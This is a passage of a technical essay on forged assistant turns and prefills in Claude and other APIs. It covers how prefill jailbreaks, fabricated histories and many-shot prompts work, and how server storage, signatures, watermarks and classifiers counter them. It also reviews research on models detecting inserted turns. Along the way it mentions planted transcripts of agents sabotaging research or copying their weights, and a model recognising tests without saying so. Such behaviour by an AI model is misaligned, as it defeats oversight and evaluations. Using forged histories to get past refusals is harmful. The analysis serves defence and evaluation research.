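Anthropic doesn't require a signature on ordinary assistant text, but since February 2026 it has limited where clients can put that text. Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February, was the first numbered Claude model to reject prefills. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) mention the change briefly but omit it from the entry for Claude Sonnet 4.6, twelve days later, although the rule covers that model and every later one. If a request to one of these models ends with a prefilled assistant message, the API returns an error. According to Anthropic's *Claude API errors*, the error message states that the conversation "must end with a user message".

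Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* says that newer models are capable enough, and follow instructions well enough, to make prefills unnecessary for most of their uses. This explains why customers can do without prefills, but not why the API now rejects them. The guide suggests a replacement for each common use.

| What the prefill did | Suggested replacement |
|---|---|
| Forced a fixed format such as JSON | Structured outputs, or a tool with a fixed list of values |
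| Skipped an introductory sentence | An instruction in the system prompt |
| Got around an unnecessary refusal | A clear request in the user message |
| Continued an interrupted reply | A user message that quotes the end of the reply and asks for the rest |
| Reminded Claude of its role or other context | Reminders in the user's turn, or context supplied through tools |

The third row confirms that honest customers used prefills to get past refusals too. Anthropic's answer is that Claude now refuses more appropriately.

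The change in the fourth row moves the client's text from the assistant role to the user role. Claude used to continue from the last word of the unfinished reply. Now it receives those words as a quotation in the user's message and starts a new reply, which can begin with a refusal.

### What the change cost developers

Structured outputs are the closest substitute for a prefilled opening brace. They force the reply to fit a schema, a formal description of the fields a program expects. The client still determines some of the reply's words, because it names the fields and can restrict a value to a fixed list. The feature left beta on Anthropic's API a week before Opus 4.6 was released. That release moved the setting that controls the feature, although the old name still worked, according to Laravel News' *Claude Opus 4.6 adds adaptive thinking, 128K output, compaction API, and more*.

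An instruction in the system prompt is weaker, because it doesn't guarantee how the reply starts. Anthropic tells customers to check the reply in their own code. Its example is a multiple-choice question about the Latin word for ant. On Opus 4.5, the client prefills "The answer is (" and Claude supplies one letter, which takes 42 input tokens and one output token. On Opus 5.5, the system prompt asks for only the letter, and the client checks that the answer is A, B or C. That request uses 60 input tokens and 32 output tokens, because the model reasons before it answers and the customer pays for the reasoning. At Opus 5.5's prices of $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, the second request costs less than a tenth of a cent, but almost five times as much as the first would.

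For some developers, finding every prefill in their code was a bigger problem than the price. In *Fixing the Claude 4.6 prefilling removal with one import change*, ProAndMax complained that there had been no deprecation period and published a wrapper for Anthropic's software library. The wrapper turns a final assistant message into a system instruction to begin the reply with those words. This moves the text and also makes it an instruction from the operator, which Claude can decline to follow.

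Other software had been sending prefills by accident. In *Bug*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user of the coding tool Antigravity described tasks on Sonnet 4.6 that ran for several minutes, used credits and then failed with the prefill error. The user suspected that the tool had added an incomplete assistant message to the history. Agno, a framework for building AI agents, had a similar problem when conversations ended with an assistant turn. *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026) describes Agno's April fix, which automatically adds a user message to the end of such conversations.

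The complaint about notice is fair for anyone who wanted the new models immediately, but older models continued to accept prefills, so existing code broke only when a customer switched. Only two models that accept prefills, Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, remain on Anthropic's own platforms after it retired Sonnet 4.5 there on 30 November. It plans to retire Opus 4.5 on 22 January 2027. Cloud companies that offer Claude set their own retirement dates. Researchers can apply for continued access to some retired models, including Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, which could help them repeat earlier prefill experiments.

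On the older models, if a customer turns on extended thinking, in which Claude reasons before answering, and also sends a prefill, the API treats extended thinking as off and returns no error. Struppek and colleagues found that prefills worked far better on OpenAI's GPT-OSS models when the prefills skipped the models' reasoning. That result may not carry over to Claude, but a customer who relies on the reasoning for safety would lose it without warning.

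### Complete turns are still allowed

Anthropic's guide says the restriction doesn't affect assistant messages before the end of the list. The guide's current example for Opus 5.5 includes an assistant turn, "Hello!", that the customer typed.

Agno's fix shows how narrow the restriction is. A request that ends with client-written assistant text fails, but it becomes valid if the client adds a user message after that text. The model then treats the text as a finished earlier turn. The restriction still matters for safety, because the model has to write the start of its reply itself and can refuse there.

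The change therefore blocks the prefill attacks of 2023 and 2024 on Anthropic's newer models, but not the fabricated turns that Russinovich and Salem tested, because their invented conversations ended with a user message. The API also accepts the format of many-shot prompts. A request can contain up to 100,000 messages, according to Anthropic's API reference, *Create a Message*. If the exchanges were as long as those in the 2024 study, about 6,000 messages would fill a million-token context window, so a prompt would never reach the message limit.

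Anthropic makes one exception to the ban on prefills, for text that one of its own models wrote. A safety classifier, a separate program that checks for dangerous content, can stop one of the newer models partway through a reply. The API may then return a single-use code, called a token, with the refusal. Within five minutes, the client can use this code to send the same request to another eligible model, with the partial reply as a final assistant message. That model accepts the prefill even if it normally rejects prefills. By default, the API returns an error if the request doesn't match the refused one.

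The code is mainly meant to reduce the price of the second attempt, but it also shows that a server can accept a model's own words while rejecting a client's. The partial reply is genuine, so the client can't substitute a different opening. But a genuine opening can still influence what follows, and the second model starts in the middle of an answer that a classifier has just stopped. The second model may have its own safeguards, so it isn't clear how much this matters in practice.

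### Conversations stored on the server

If the provider stores the conversation, the client doesn't need to resend the model's earlier replies. But this protects the history only if the client can't add assistant turns. Anthropic offers two kinds of storage, which differ in whether they let the client do so.

The first is message threads, which Anthropic introduced as a beta feature on 2 November 2026. The client's first request asks the server to keep the conversation, and the reply includes an identifier. The next request sends that identifier and only the new messages. Later entries in Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* describe the benefits as smaller requests and a shorter wait for the first token of the reply. They don't present threads as a security feature.

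Threads would be a poor security feature. A client can start one with an ordinary request, which can contain invented assistant turns, so it could apparently store a fabricated history at the beginning. Threads also expire five minutes after the last request, and the server deletes them within an hour of their last use. An app whose user returns days later still needs its own copy of the conversation, and the API has to accept that copy.

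The second kind is Claude Managed Agents, in beta since April, where Anthropic runs both the model and the software that lets it carry out long tasks. The conversation takes place in a session on Anthropic's servers. Anthropic's *Session event stream* divides the session into events the customer sends and events the customer receives. The customer can send user messages, tool results, approvals of tool calls and, on supported models, system messages, but the agent's messages come only from the session.

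The same restriction applies when customers create a session. Since July, they have been able to start one with up to 50 events already in it, but these can only be user messages or definitions of the outcome they want. A session keeps its history until the customer deletes it, so a returning user can continue without sending an old transcript.

This is the clearest case on Anthropic's platform of storage protecting assistant turns. The customer can't insert a reply in which Claude agrees to something, or cut a warning out of a real one. But the customer still controls many other parts of the conversation. If an agent uses a tool that runs on the customer's computer, the customer sends back the result and could invent it. The customer also writes the agent's system prompt, and can paste an imaginary dialogue into a user message. The restaurant's assistant from the earlier example would be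 safe from a forged message saying it had checked an inspector's badge, but not from a forged result of the check.

A stored history also records where each piece of text came from, so the server can base rules on it. Since October, the tool that fetches web pages in these sessions has accepted only addresses that already appeared in certain places, such as a user message or a search result. An address that appears only in Claude's own output, the system prompt, an attached document or the output of most other tools doesn't count. Anthropic added the rule to make it harder for an attacker to extract private data, for example by getting the agent to request an address that contains the data. The server can apply the rule using the stored history, without relying on the model's judgment.

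The table compares the options that Anthropic documents. "Client" in the fifth column means that the client resends the history each time.

| Interface | Assistant turns written by the client | Prefill | System messages from the customer | Who keeps the history | Mark on client-written assistant turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages API, Claude 4.5 and older | Accepted | Accepted | At the start | Client | None documented |
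| Messages API, Claude 4.6 and newer | Accepted | Rejected, except to resume a refused reply | At the start; also later on supported models | Client | None documented |
| Messages API with threads | Apparently accepted when the thread starts | Depends on the model | Depends on the model | Anthropic, briefly | None documented |
| Managed Agents | Not accepted | Not accepted | In the agent's settings; also later on supported models | Anthropic, until the customer deletes the session | Not needed |

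OpenAI has also offered stored conversations for some time. In its older system of threads, now deprecated, the client supplied both the content and the role of each message it added, according to OpenAI's *Messages*. Later edits could change only a message's metadata, the notes attached to it, and not its text. This kept the record stable, but the stored role didn't show who had written a message the client added, because the client had chosen that role.

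OpenAI now also has an Agents API, with sessions whose saved state a client can retrieve if its connection fails. For ordinary requests, OpenAI's guide still explains how to construct a past conversation by hand, as in the knock-knock joke. A customer who chooses storage can trust its own records more, but other customers can still send invented histories.

### Telling the model which turns are genuine

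A less restrictive approach would be to accept invented turns and mark them as invented for the model. Anthropic's documentation for its Messages API doesn't describe such a mark. With newer models, the API does check that the history before the model's own returned reasoning is unchanged, but a plain text turn need not contain reasoning.

The API combines consecutive assistant messages in a request into a single turn. If a client adds an invented sentence as a separate message after a genuine reply from Claude, the model therefore receives one longer reply with no sign of where the genuine text ends.

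Customers can label invented text as an example. Anthropic advises them to put worked examples inside labelled tags so that Claude can distinguish them from instructions. In 2023, OpenAI advised naming sample speakers "example_user" and "example_assistant", which had a similar effect. These labels are voluntary, so someone who wants an invented turn to pass as real will leave them out.

The server already has some of what it would need for a mark that doesn't rely on the customer's honesty. One part is cache diagnostics, a tool Anthropic introduced in May to help customers save money. The client sends the ID of the previous reply, and the server compares a fingerprint of the request that produced it with one of the new request. If the server couldn't reuse its cached copy of the conversation, it reports why. The comparison can reveal an edited history, but it happens only when the client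 asks for it, and the report goes to the client, not the model.

Clients can also use compaction. When a conversation gets too long, the client can ask the server to summarise it, then send the summary in place of the old messages. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* describes a version that returns a signed block, so in principle the server can distinguish its own summary from one that the client wrote. This lets the many honest clients that need to shorten a history do so without inventing an assistant turn. The signature doesn't guarantee that the summary is accurate, because the client can replace the standard instructions for writing it, and the messages it summarises may be fabricated.

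Anthropic also began watermarking text from Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, and from three older models in November. A text watermark is a pattern in word choice that software can detect but readers normally don't notice. A server could look for this pattern in returned assistant turns and tell the model which ones seem genuine. The release notes don't describe this use.

A watermark would be an unreliable check of whether a reply is genuine. A reply as short as "Who's there?" has too few words for a clear pattern. A long reply might keep its watermark after a client added the word "not" to the most important sentence or moved the whole reply into another conversation. Some genuine text would also fail, since Sonnet 4.6 may leave the watermark out when a customer changes the randomness settings. Signatures or stored copies would be much better evidence.

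Storing copies may not add much work for the most capable models, since Anthropic already requires 30 days of data retention for Claude Fable 5 and its successors, unless it authorises an exception. But customers may have good reasons to object if data retained for a limited purpose is also searched during every request.

### Screening the request and the reply

Providers also use safeguards that don't depend on who wrote the history. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June, has safety classifiers that check each request and the reply as the model writes it. OpenAI's block on 256-exchange prompts, described earlier, also screens prompts before they reach the model.

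A fabricated turn can make a model more willing to give dangerous instructions, but those instructions still appear in the reply, where a classifier can detect and block them. A classifier that screens requests can also catch harmful material in the fabricated turns, if it checks text in every role.

When a classifier stops a request, the API returns a refusal that usually includes the type of risk. Opus 5.5 runs classifiers for cybersecurity and biology, and the API may also decline attempts to make the model reproduce its internal reasoning. Customers can choose to have Anthropic automatically send a declined request to another model.

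Anthropic hasn't published error rates with these announcements, but its billing gives a small clue. In June it stopped charging for refusals that arrive before any output. In September it resumed charging for them in three categories, including biology, where it said it had measured few false positives (harmless requests that the classifier wrongly stops). Cybersecurity was not one of the three, which may mean that mistakes are more common there, since legitimate security work can look much like an attack.

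Screening works best when the text is dangerous regardless of who receives it, and is less useful when the harm depends on a false fact. The restaurant's cleaning records contain nothing that a biology or cybersecurity classifier should stop, and neither does advice to drive into a garage that is too low for the vehicle. A classifier that reads the conversation may also be misled by the same invented facts as the model. If the provider stops a reply partway through, the client may already have received the first part.

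After a violation, the provider has to decide whom to hold responsible. Since October, a business that passes its customers' requests to Claude has been able to tell Anthropic which customer each request is for. Anthropic can then restrict that customer's access without cutting off the whole business. This helps when a customer forges a conversation history and the business's app relays it, as long as the business has identified the customer correctly.

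## Whether a model can tell that it did not write a turn

Anthropic's API accepts invented assistant turns without marking them, so a model has only the text to help it tell whether it wrote a turn. Researchers call a model's ability to recognise assistant text that someone else inserted or edited prefill awareness, whether the text is a prefill or a complete earlier turn. A model with this ability could disregard a forged turn without help from the server. But researchers also write assistant turns for many safety tests, and a model that recognised them might behave better in the test than elsewhere.

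### What the text can reveal

The chat template produces the same tokens whoever typed a reply, so the only evidence of authorship in the reply is how likely the model was to write it. Let *P* be the probability that the model would write a particular text at that point in the conversation, and *Q* the probability that a forger would. By Bayes' rule,

odds of forgery after reading = odds of forgery before reading × *Q* / *P*.

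The fraction *Q* / *P* is called the likelihood ratio. Suppose a user asks "Tea or coffee?" and the model would answer "coffee" 2% of the time and "tea" otherwise. One conversation in ten contains a forged answer, and the forger always writes "coffee". If the model finds "coffee" in its earlier turn, it should multiply the starting odds of forgery, 1 to 9, by 1 ÷ 0.02, or 50. The odds become 50 to 9, an 85% chance of forgery. If the forger always writes "tea" instead and the model finds "tea", the ratio is 1 ÷ 0.98 and the chance of forgery stays close to 10%.

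Small differences in style add up over a long text. If each token is on average 5% more likely to come from the forger than from the model, the ratio is about 1.6 after ten tokens and about 130 after a hundred. But if the forger imitates the model perfectly, *Q* equals *P* for every text, and a longer text doesn't help.

If a model refuses dangerous requests, a forged turn that agrees to one has to contain something the model would seldom write, however well the forgery imitates its style. False facts are easier for an attacker to hide. If a forged user message gives the wrong height for a van, a forged reply that repeats the number may be exactly what the model would have said.

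This calculation describes an ideal reader who knows both probabilities. A model computes *P* as it processes each token, but it lacks information about the forger's habits and may not use *P*. *Know Thyself?* (2025) reports that most models scored below 90% when asked whether they had written a text. If one text in ten were its own, a model could score 90% by always answering no. Scores fell as the texts got longer, whereas an ideal reader's would rise. When the models had to name which of ten models had written a text, they did little better than guessing.

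### When style outweighs the label

The role label can't prove who wrote a text, but it should at least indicate to the model which text is supposed to be its own. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal states, to test how well the label does this.

A probe trained on ordinary conversations would learn that questions come from users and explanations from assistants. To avoid this, the researchers placed the same passages of web text under each of five labels: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. The probe could then learn only what the label changed.

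They then applied the probe to a short conversation about gardening with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. With the correct labels, the model's reasoning scored 85% as reasoning on average, while the user's words scored 3%. When the researchers removed all the labels, the reasoning still scored 83%. When they put the entire conversation under the user label, the reasoning scored 85% as reasoning and 2% as user text.

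The pattern was similar in 200 real conversations and four open-weight models. Even under a tool label, users' words scored between 76% and 88% as user text and never more than 20% as tool text. Style also affected behaviour. Harmful requests succeeded 61% of the time when text in a user's message imitated the model's reasoning, but 10% of the time when a rewrite kept the argument and removed the style.

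The evidence doesn't quite support Ye and colleagues' conclusion that a model cannot distinguish text that sounds like a role from text that has that role. A probe measures one pattern in the model's internal states, and the real label is still in the token sequence, where other parts of the network can use it. In Kaya and colleagues' chatbot test, similar wording worked only in an assistant message, so the label affected behaviour. Ye and colleagues also probed only models with 20 to 120 billion parameters.

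A more cautious reading is that style and label both affect the same internal signal, and style often has the larger effect. If so, the model is likely to treat a forged turn as its own when the turn matches its usual style, and may detect one written in someone else's style even under the assistant label.

### More certainty on its own text

A model may also react to authorship without reporting it. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked for such a reaction in how certain a model is about the next token. They measured this with entropy,

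*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*,

where the sum covers every possible next token and *p* is its probability. Entropy is zero when the model is sure of the next token and rises as the probability spreads over more options.

The entropy of a model's next-token predictions was three to four times lower on its own output than on other text. For Llama 3.1 70B, the median was 0.02 on its own chat replies, which means it usually assigned nearly all the probability to one token. On ordinary web pages the median was 1.74, roughly equivalent to a choice between six equally likely tokens.

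That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of authorship, because web pages differ from chat replies in other ways too. The researchers therefore had five chat models answer the same 20 prompts and gave every model all the answers. Each model was more certain when processing its own answers than any other model's. This was true of both models in every pair, so the cause wasn't simply that one model wrote more predictable text. The difference was much smaller than for web pages, between 0.1 and 0.4 for models of about 70 billion parameters.

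The effect was essentially absent in models of about 2 billion parameters and grew with each size class the researchers tested. This may help explain why small models show so little prefill awareness.

The developer of OLMo-3 32B has published copies of the model from several stages of training, so the researchers could see when the effect appeared. The base model didn't have it. After supervised fine-tuning on sample answers, the model was more certain on its own text, but only under the assistant label. The next stage, which trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers, extended the effect to text under the user label and text with no label. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers then strengthened it. Supervised fine-tuning and training on answer pairs don't require the model to learn from its own replies, so it's not clear why they produce the effect.

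Part of the explanation seems to be surprise, defined as *S* = −log *p* for the token that actually appears. If a token is more surprising than the model expected, the model becomes less certain about what comes next. The researchers fitted a simple formula to this:

Δ*H* / *H* ≈ *a* × (*S* − *H*) / *H* + *β*.

Here Δ*H* is the change in entropy after the token, and *H* is the entropy before it, which equals the token's expected surprise. The constant *a*, which measures sensitivity to unexpected tokens, was similar for base and chat models. The constant *β* was near zero for web text but strongly negative in chat format, so in a chat, entropy fell even after a token that was exactly as surprising as expected. When the researchers pushed the model's internal states towards those typical of high surprise, entropy rose, which shows that this signal affects the model's predictions.

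The surprisal of a whole text is −log *P*, where *P* is the probability the model assigns to that text. The model therefore tracks the text's likelihood under itself, which is one of the two terms in the likelihood ratio, but it may still be unable to identify who wrote the text.

### Comparing a reply with what the model had planned

A model can also check a reply against what it was about to say. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes an experiment in which Claude models read a sentence and had to give the word that came to mind. The experimenter prefilled an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked the model whether it had meant to say that. The models usually answered that it was an accident.

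In a second version, the experimenter added the internal pattern for "bread" to the model's states at the earlier sentence, before the prefilled word. Claude Opus 4.1 then often accepted the word as intended and invented a reason for it. Adding the pattern for a different word, or adding "bread" after the prefill, didn't have the same effect. The model apparently compared the word with its state just before the reply. The effect was strongest in Opus 4 and 4.1 and weaker in several other Claude models.

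Lindsey stresses that such abilities are highly unreliable in current models. The test was also easy, because the model is extremely unlikely to give a random word as its own answer, so the likelihood ratio is enormous.

Asvin G. and Lindsey made a similar comparison in Llama 3.1 70B. When they asked it to think of a food, it tended to settle on one before writing anything. When they prefilled "Haggis is" after this open request, the model was less certain about the rest of its answer than when the user had asked about haggis. The base model was more certain after the open request.

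They then told the model to answer and report whether someone had prefilled the start of its answer. On five topics where it reliably detected a prefill, it assigned "prefilled" a probability between 0.56 and 0.99. They then replaced the model's stored states for the open request with those for the matching specific one, as if the user had asked about haggis. The probability fell below 0.01 for four topics and to 0.16 for the fifth. The reverse replacement made the model classify answers it had freely written as prefilled.

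The replacement worked even when the researchers made it after the answer was complete, just before the verdict, so the model seems to make this comparison only when it needs to report. The researchers also split the change into two parts, one within the patterns that track entropy and surprise and one outside them. The first part did not change the verdict, and the second reproduced the whole effect. The signal that changes the model's certainty is therefore separate from the one behind its explicit answer, and a model could have the first signal without being able to report it.

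Neither comparison gives the model a private memory of having written something. Its states at the earlier sentence depend only on the text up to that point, so they are the same whether a genuine reply or a forged one follows. A forged reply that matches the plan will pass the check, as "bread" did once the matching pattern was in place.

### Asking models directly

*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test. The team, which included researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, used 1,527 harmless choices, such as between indie games and blockbuster games, because a model may reject harmful text for its content without noticing that someone else wrote it.

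The team first asked each model every question in seven phrasings and kept only the questions on which its preference never changed. For Claude Opus 4.5, this left 652 questions. Eight models accepted prefills and had enough stable preferences for the main test.

The researchers then inserted text arguing for the option the model didn't prefer. They inserted it as the start of the model's reasoning, as the first 25 or so words of its answer, or as a complete earlier turn, after which the user asked for a final choice. In the main comparison, the tested model had written the inserted text itself when instructed to argue for that option.

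They scored detection and resistance separately. A model detected the insertion if, when asked afterwards, it said that it hadn't written some of the text attributed to it. It had to answer without reasoning first. A model resisted if its final choice went against the inserted text, whether or not it had detected the insertion.

Opus 4.5 reached a balanced accuracy of 67.6% on tampered reasoning. This score is the average of two rates, the share of tampered replies that the model flags and the share of genuine replies that it accepts. Opus 4.5 accepted every genuine reply, so

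67.6% = (share flagged + 100%) ÷ 2,

and the share flagged was about 35%. A model that never flags anything would score 50%. The table gives the results for Opus 4.5 by type of tampering.

| Inserted text | Flagged | Resisted but not flagged | Flagged but followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the reasoning | 35% | 25% | 11% |
| Start of the answer | 35% | 12% | 28% |
| Complete earlier turn | 9% | 28% | 4% |

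A flag from Opus 4.5 is therefore strong evidence of tampering, but the absence of one is only weak evidence that a turn is genuine. If half of all earlier turns were forged and the model flagged 9% of those and no genuine ones, an unflagged turn would still have about a 48% chance of being forged. Anthropic's newer models also still accept forged complete earlier turns.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was better at detection, flagging 89% of the tampered reasoning and 66% of the tampered answers, but it also wrongly flagged up to 4% of its genuine replies. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash did somewhat better than chance. The other four, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3, flagged almost nothing. The models answered different sets of questions, so small differences between them mean little.

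The detection rate depended heavily on the wording of the final question. With the strongest prompting, Opus 4.5 flagged 95% of the tampered reasoning. But Anthropic's API doesn't let clients write Claude's real reasoning, so the team had put this text in the visible reply, inside a thinking tag. When Opus 4.5 explained why it had flagged such a reply, it mentioned the odd structure 97% of the time, mainly the tag, which it rarely writes when answering casual questions. It may therefore have flagged the text more because of the formatting than because it recognized that it hadn't written it.

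For complete earlier turns, the model's balanced accuracy rose from near chance to between 69% and 72% when it could reason first or received a description of how such tampering works. It scored lower on all three types when given a less leading question, which asked only whether it had written every word.

A warning in the system prompt also helped, raising detection by 24 to 28 percentage points and resistance by 17 to 45. But in conversations where the earlier turn was genuine, the warning made Opus 4.5 wrongly move away from its earlier answer more often, in 12% of cases instead of 1%.

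### Noticing the style, resisting the content

Detection and resistance depend on different things. When another model rephrased the inserted text without changing its argument, the odds of flagging it rose almost fivefold for Opus 4.5 and more than twentyfold for Haiku 4.5. The rephrasing had almost no effect on resistance, which depended on whether the text argued against the model's preference. Text that did so raised the odds of a reversal by a factor of 6 to 32, depending on the model.

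Wang and colleagues also inserted passages in pirate dialect. Sonnet 4.5 flagged 99.7% of them, Opus 4.5 flagged 93%, and DeepSeek V3 flagged none in 2,076 attempts. The dialect must have been overwhelming evidence that the model had not written the passages, so DeepSeek V3's failure was in how it used or reported that evidence.

Detection fell, however, when the researchers gave the writer of the inserted text five of the model's genuine replies to imitate. The share of tampering that Opus 4.5 flagged dropped from 34%, 35% and 9% for the three types to 6%, 0% and 0%. The model's resistance also fell, but by less. Anyone who can send requests to a model can collect five of its replies, so detection gives little protection against a careful forger.

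On serious questions, the content should reveal a forgery, because the model would rarely have written it. The team tested this with 331 questions about ethics and traits such as power-seeking. Opus 4.5 resisted tampered reasoning 87% of the time, up from 49%, but its balanced accuracy at detecting tampering fell from 67% to 53%, close to chance.

Opus 4.5 usually treated the bad text as a trick question or as its own mistake. In one case, a forged turn said it was wrong to wake a niece for school. The model reversed the answer and said its first response had been "overthinking it to an absurd degree". That is enough to avoid a bad answer, but a model that treats a forged error as its own may also accept a forged fact that looks reasonable.

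### Evidence that models seldom mention

These findings are consistent with each other if a model has some information about who wrote a text but rarely uses it. The entropy studies show that this information exists, and direct questions elicit some of it, but ordinary conversations don't include such questions.

Wang and colleagues took 198 existing conversations, replaced one assistant turn in different ways, and asked 14 models to continue them. Each model received 2,772 versions, including some with no replacement. Only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever mentioned tampering, each in fewer than 1% of its continuations.

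When the team asked the models directly, Opus 4.6 was the best of the 14 at telling replaced turns from original ones. It scored 0.80, which is the chance that it rated a random replaced turn as more suspicious than a random original. Guessing would score 0.5. GPT-4o scored 0.43 and GPT-4.1 Mini 0.34, so they tended to rate the original turns as more suspicious. The conversations came from public collections, so the tested models hadn't written the original turns either. This part of the study therefore measures whether a model can detect a turn that is unlike the rest, which is easier to test fairly but isn't quite self-recognition.

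Reasoning models seem no better at noticing changes to their own reasoning. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) edited the reasoning of four large open-weight models in half of the cases and told the models that this might have happened. Accuracy was modestly above the 50% expected from guessing, and the difference could often have been due to chance. In many cases, the models did no better than chance even when the second half of their reasoning was missing. Without the warning, accuracy was at chance.

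The models spotted changes in another model's reasoning about as well as changes in their own. Napa and colleagues infer that the models were noticing flaws in the reasoning rather than recognising their own style. When told that someone had inserted one irrelevant step, the models found it between 42.5% and 89.5% of the time on one set of questions. For a missing or reworded step, the rate was in the low single digits.

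This doesn't contradict the entropy results, which came from other models and didn't depend on what the models reported. A model can be more certain when predicting its own text and still be unable to use that difference in its answer.

### False clues

Models may be right for the wrong reason when they claim or deny having written a text. Wang and colleagues asked models about long records of coding tasks, some their own and some from other models. Gemini and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim a record if the task had succeeded. Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed a successful repair by Claude Sonnet 4.5, adding, "I remember the whole thinking process." Opus 4.6 instead disowned nearly all the records, including most of its own successful ones.

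Formatting also distorted the test results. The evaluation software had attached tags to GPT-5.2's messages when it reloaded them. People viewing the transcripts couldn't see the tags, but the models received them, and Opus 4.5 sometimes cited them as proof that it wasn't the author. Removing the tags changed its answers about chat transcripts by 24 percentage points.

No model did well on every type of record. On coding tasks, Opus 4.5 scored 80% with the standard question and GPT-5.2 scored 41%; chance is 50%. On ordinary chats, Opus 4.5 scored 52% and GPT-5.2 scored 74%. A model with a general ability to recognise its own work would score more evenly, so each model was probably relying on clues that happened to appear in one type of record.

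Training a model to distrust any assistant turn that doesn't sound like its own would also cause problems for customers who write assistant turns for honest reasons. The model would often correctly detect that it hadn't written the text but mistakenly treat it as an attack.

### Tests that use planted transcripts

Serious misbehaviour is rare, so researchers studying it often write the beginning of the transcript themselves. Wang and colleagues used 500 synthetic transcripts in which an AI agent does something seriously wrong, such as sabotaging research or copying its own weights to another computer. They cut each transcript off near the end and had a model write the next message, to see whether it would continue misbehaving.

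Newer models usually didn't continue the earlier misbehaviour. GPT-5.2 avoided doing so about 94% of the time, compared with about 58% for the much older Claude 3 Haiku. The newer model may be more inclined to correct course, or better at recognising that the actions were wrong. But it may also have recognised that it hadn't written the earlier turns, or that the situation was a test. In either of those last two cases, the result is weak evidence of what the model would do after really starting to misbehave.

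When the team asked Opus 4.5 whether it had written the earlier messages, it said no for 88% of the transcripts. Suppose a model recognises 88% of the planted transcripts as not its own and behaves well in all of them, but continues the misbehaviour in half of the remaining 12%. It would behave well in 94% of the test overall. If it had really written the earlier turns and took them as its own, it would continue the misbehaviour half the time.

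That is close to a worst case. The 88% figure should be treated with caution because the team had no genuine transcripts of Opus 4.5 behaving this badly, so they couldn't measure how often it would disown its own misconduct. It may deny any serious wrongdoing. A correct answer afterwards also doesn't prove that the model used this knowledge when it chose what to do.

A planted history can affect the result even if the model never recognises it as planted. Asvin G. and Lindsey point out that a prefill puts a model in an unfamiliar state, so it may behave differently than it naturally would. This could bias the result in either direction, because the model might resist text that clashes with its habits, or it might continue a bad plan it would never have begun, to stay consistent.

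Researchers can reduce the problem by having the tested model write the planted text, using its real replies as style examples. They can also check the raw request for stray tags and ask the model afterwards who wrote the earlier turns. Reporting detection and resistance separately would show whether good behaviour occurs mostly in transcripts that the model does not attribute to itself. These methods don't make a planted history equivalent to a real one, because some actions are so out of character for the model that no writing style can make them likely.

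Checking the newest models is harder. Opus 4.6, the most recent model that Wang and colleagues tested, already rejects prefills, so outside researchers can't write the start of its reply. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5, released later, recognises at significant rates that it is being tested and doesn't always say so. Recognising a test is a broader ability than recognising a forged turn, so these rates don't show how often Mythos 5 would catch one. But researchers can't assume that a planted transcript has gone unnoticed just because the model's reply doesn't question it.

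## Tying the model's reasoning to an unchanged history

A model often fails to detect that someone else wrote one of its earlier turns, but a provider's server can check parts of a returned history exactly. It can check a reasoning model's encrypted reasoning, which several APIs send to the client and receive back with the next request. Since September 2026, Anthropic has used these encrypted records to detect changes to the conversation before them. It did this to stop others from copying Claude's reasoning, not to catch forged turns, and clients can still invent assistant messages.

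### Why clients carry reasoning they can't read

A model that stops to use a tool needs its earlier reasoning when it resumes. In Google's *Thought signatures*, a user asks Gemini to check a flight and, if it is delayed, book a taxi for two hours before departure. Gemini ends its first reply with a call to a flight-lookup tool. The client runs the lookup and sends a new request with the result, which shows that the flight is delayed until noon. Gemini then has to continue its plan by ordering a taxi for 10 a.m. On a stateless API, Gemini no longer has the reasoning behind that plan unless the client sends it back.

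Google therefore attaches an encrypted "thought signature" to Gemini's request for the lookup, and the client returns the signature with the result. The edition of Google's *Thought signatures* for cloud customers calls the signature a "save state".

Anthropic at first sent the model's reasoning as ordinary text. According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, while Claude 4 models return a summary and put the full version, encrypted, in a field called the signature. This field is part of a record called a thinking block. Anthropic's *Thinking* explains that a different model writes the summary, and that newer models omit the summary unless the customer asks for it.

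The encrypted copy hides the reasoning and lets the API verify that Claude produced it. If a block has no summary and the client adds its own text there, the server ignores that text and decrypts the signature instead. A client therefore can't write the start of Claude's real reasoning, which Struppek and colleagues were able to do with open-weight models.

OpenAI's equivalent is the encrypted reasoning item, which it offers to customers whose conversations aren't stored, including those in its zero data retention programme. In its specification, quoted in the forum thread *How to use reasoning.encrypted_content with store=False (stateless)*, OpenAI tells clients that manage their own history to include these items in later requests.

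The three companies' rules leave room for history that has no encrypted reasoning.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google, Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the client receives | Thinking block with an encrypted signature | Reasoning item with encrypted content | Thought signature attached to part of the reply |
| When to send it back | Required during tool use, otherwise recommended | Whenever the client manages the history | Required for tool calls in the current turn, otherwise recommended |
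| History without it | Assistant turns don't need a thinking block | Clients can write assistant messages by hand | Text needs no signature, and tool calls can use a placeholder |

Google documents the most explicit exception, fixed placeholder values that a client can put in the signature field to skip the check. Otherwise, Gemini 3 returns an error if a tool call in the current turn, which starts with the user's latest ordinary message, lacks a required signature. The placeholders are meant for tool calls that Gemini didn't make, such as those in a conversation started with another company's model. Google strongly discourages inserting such calls and warns that the placeholders make the model perform worse, but a client can use them to insert a tool call that no model made.

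### What Anthropic's check compares

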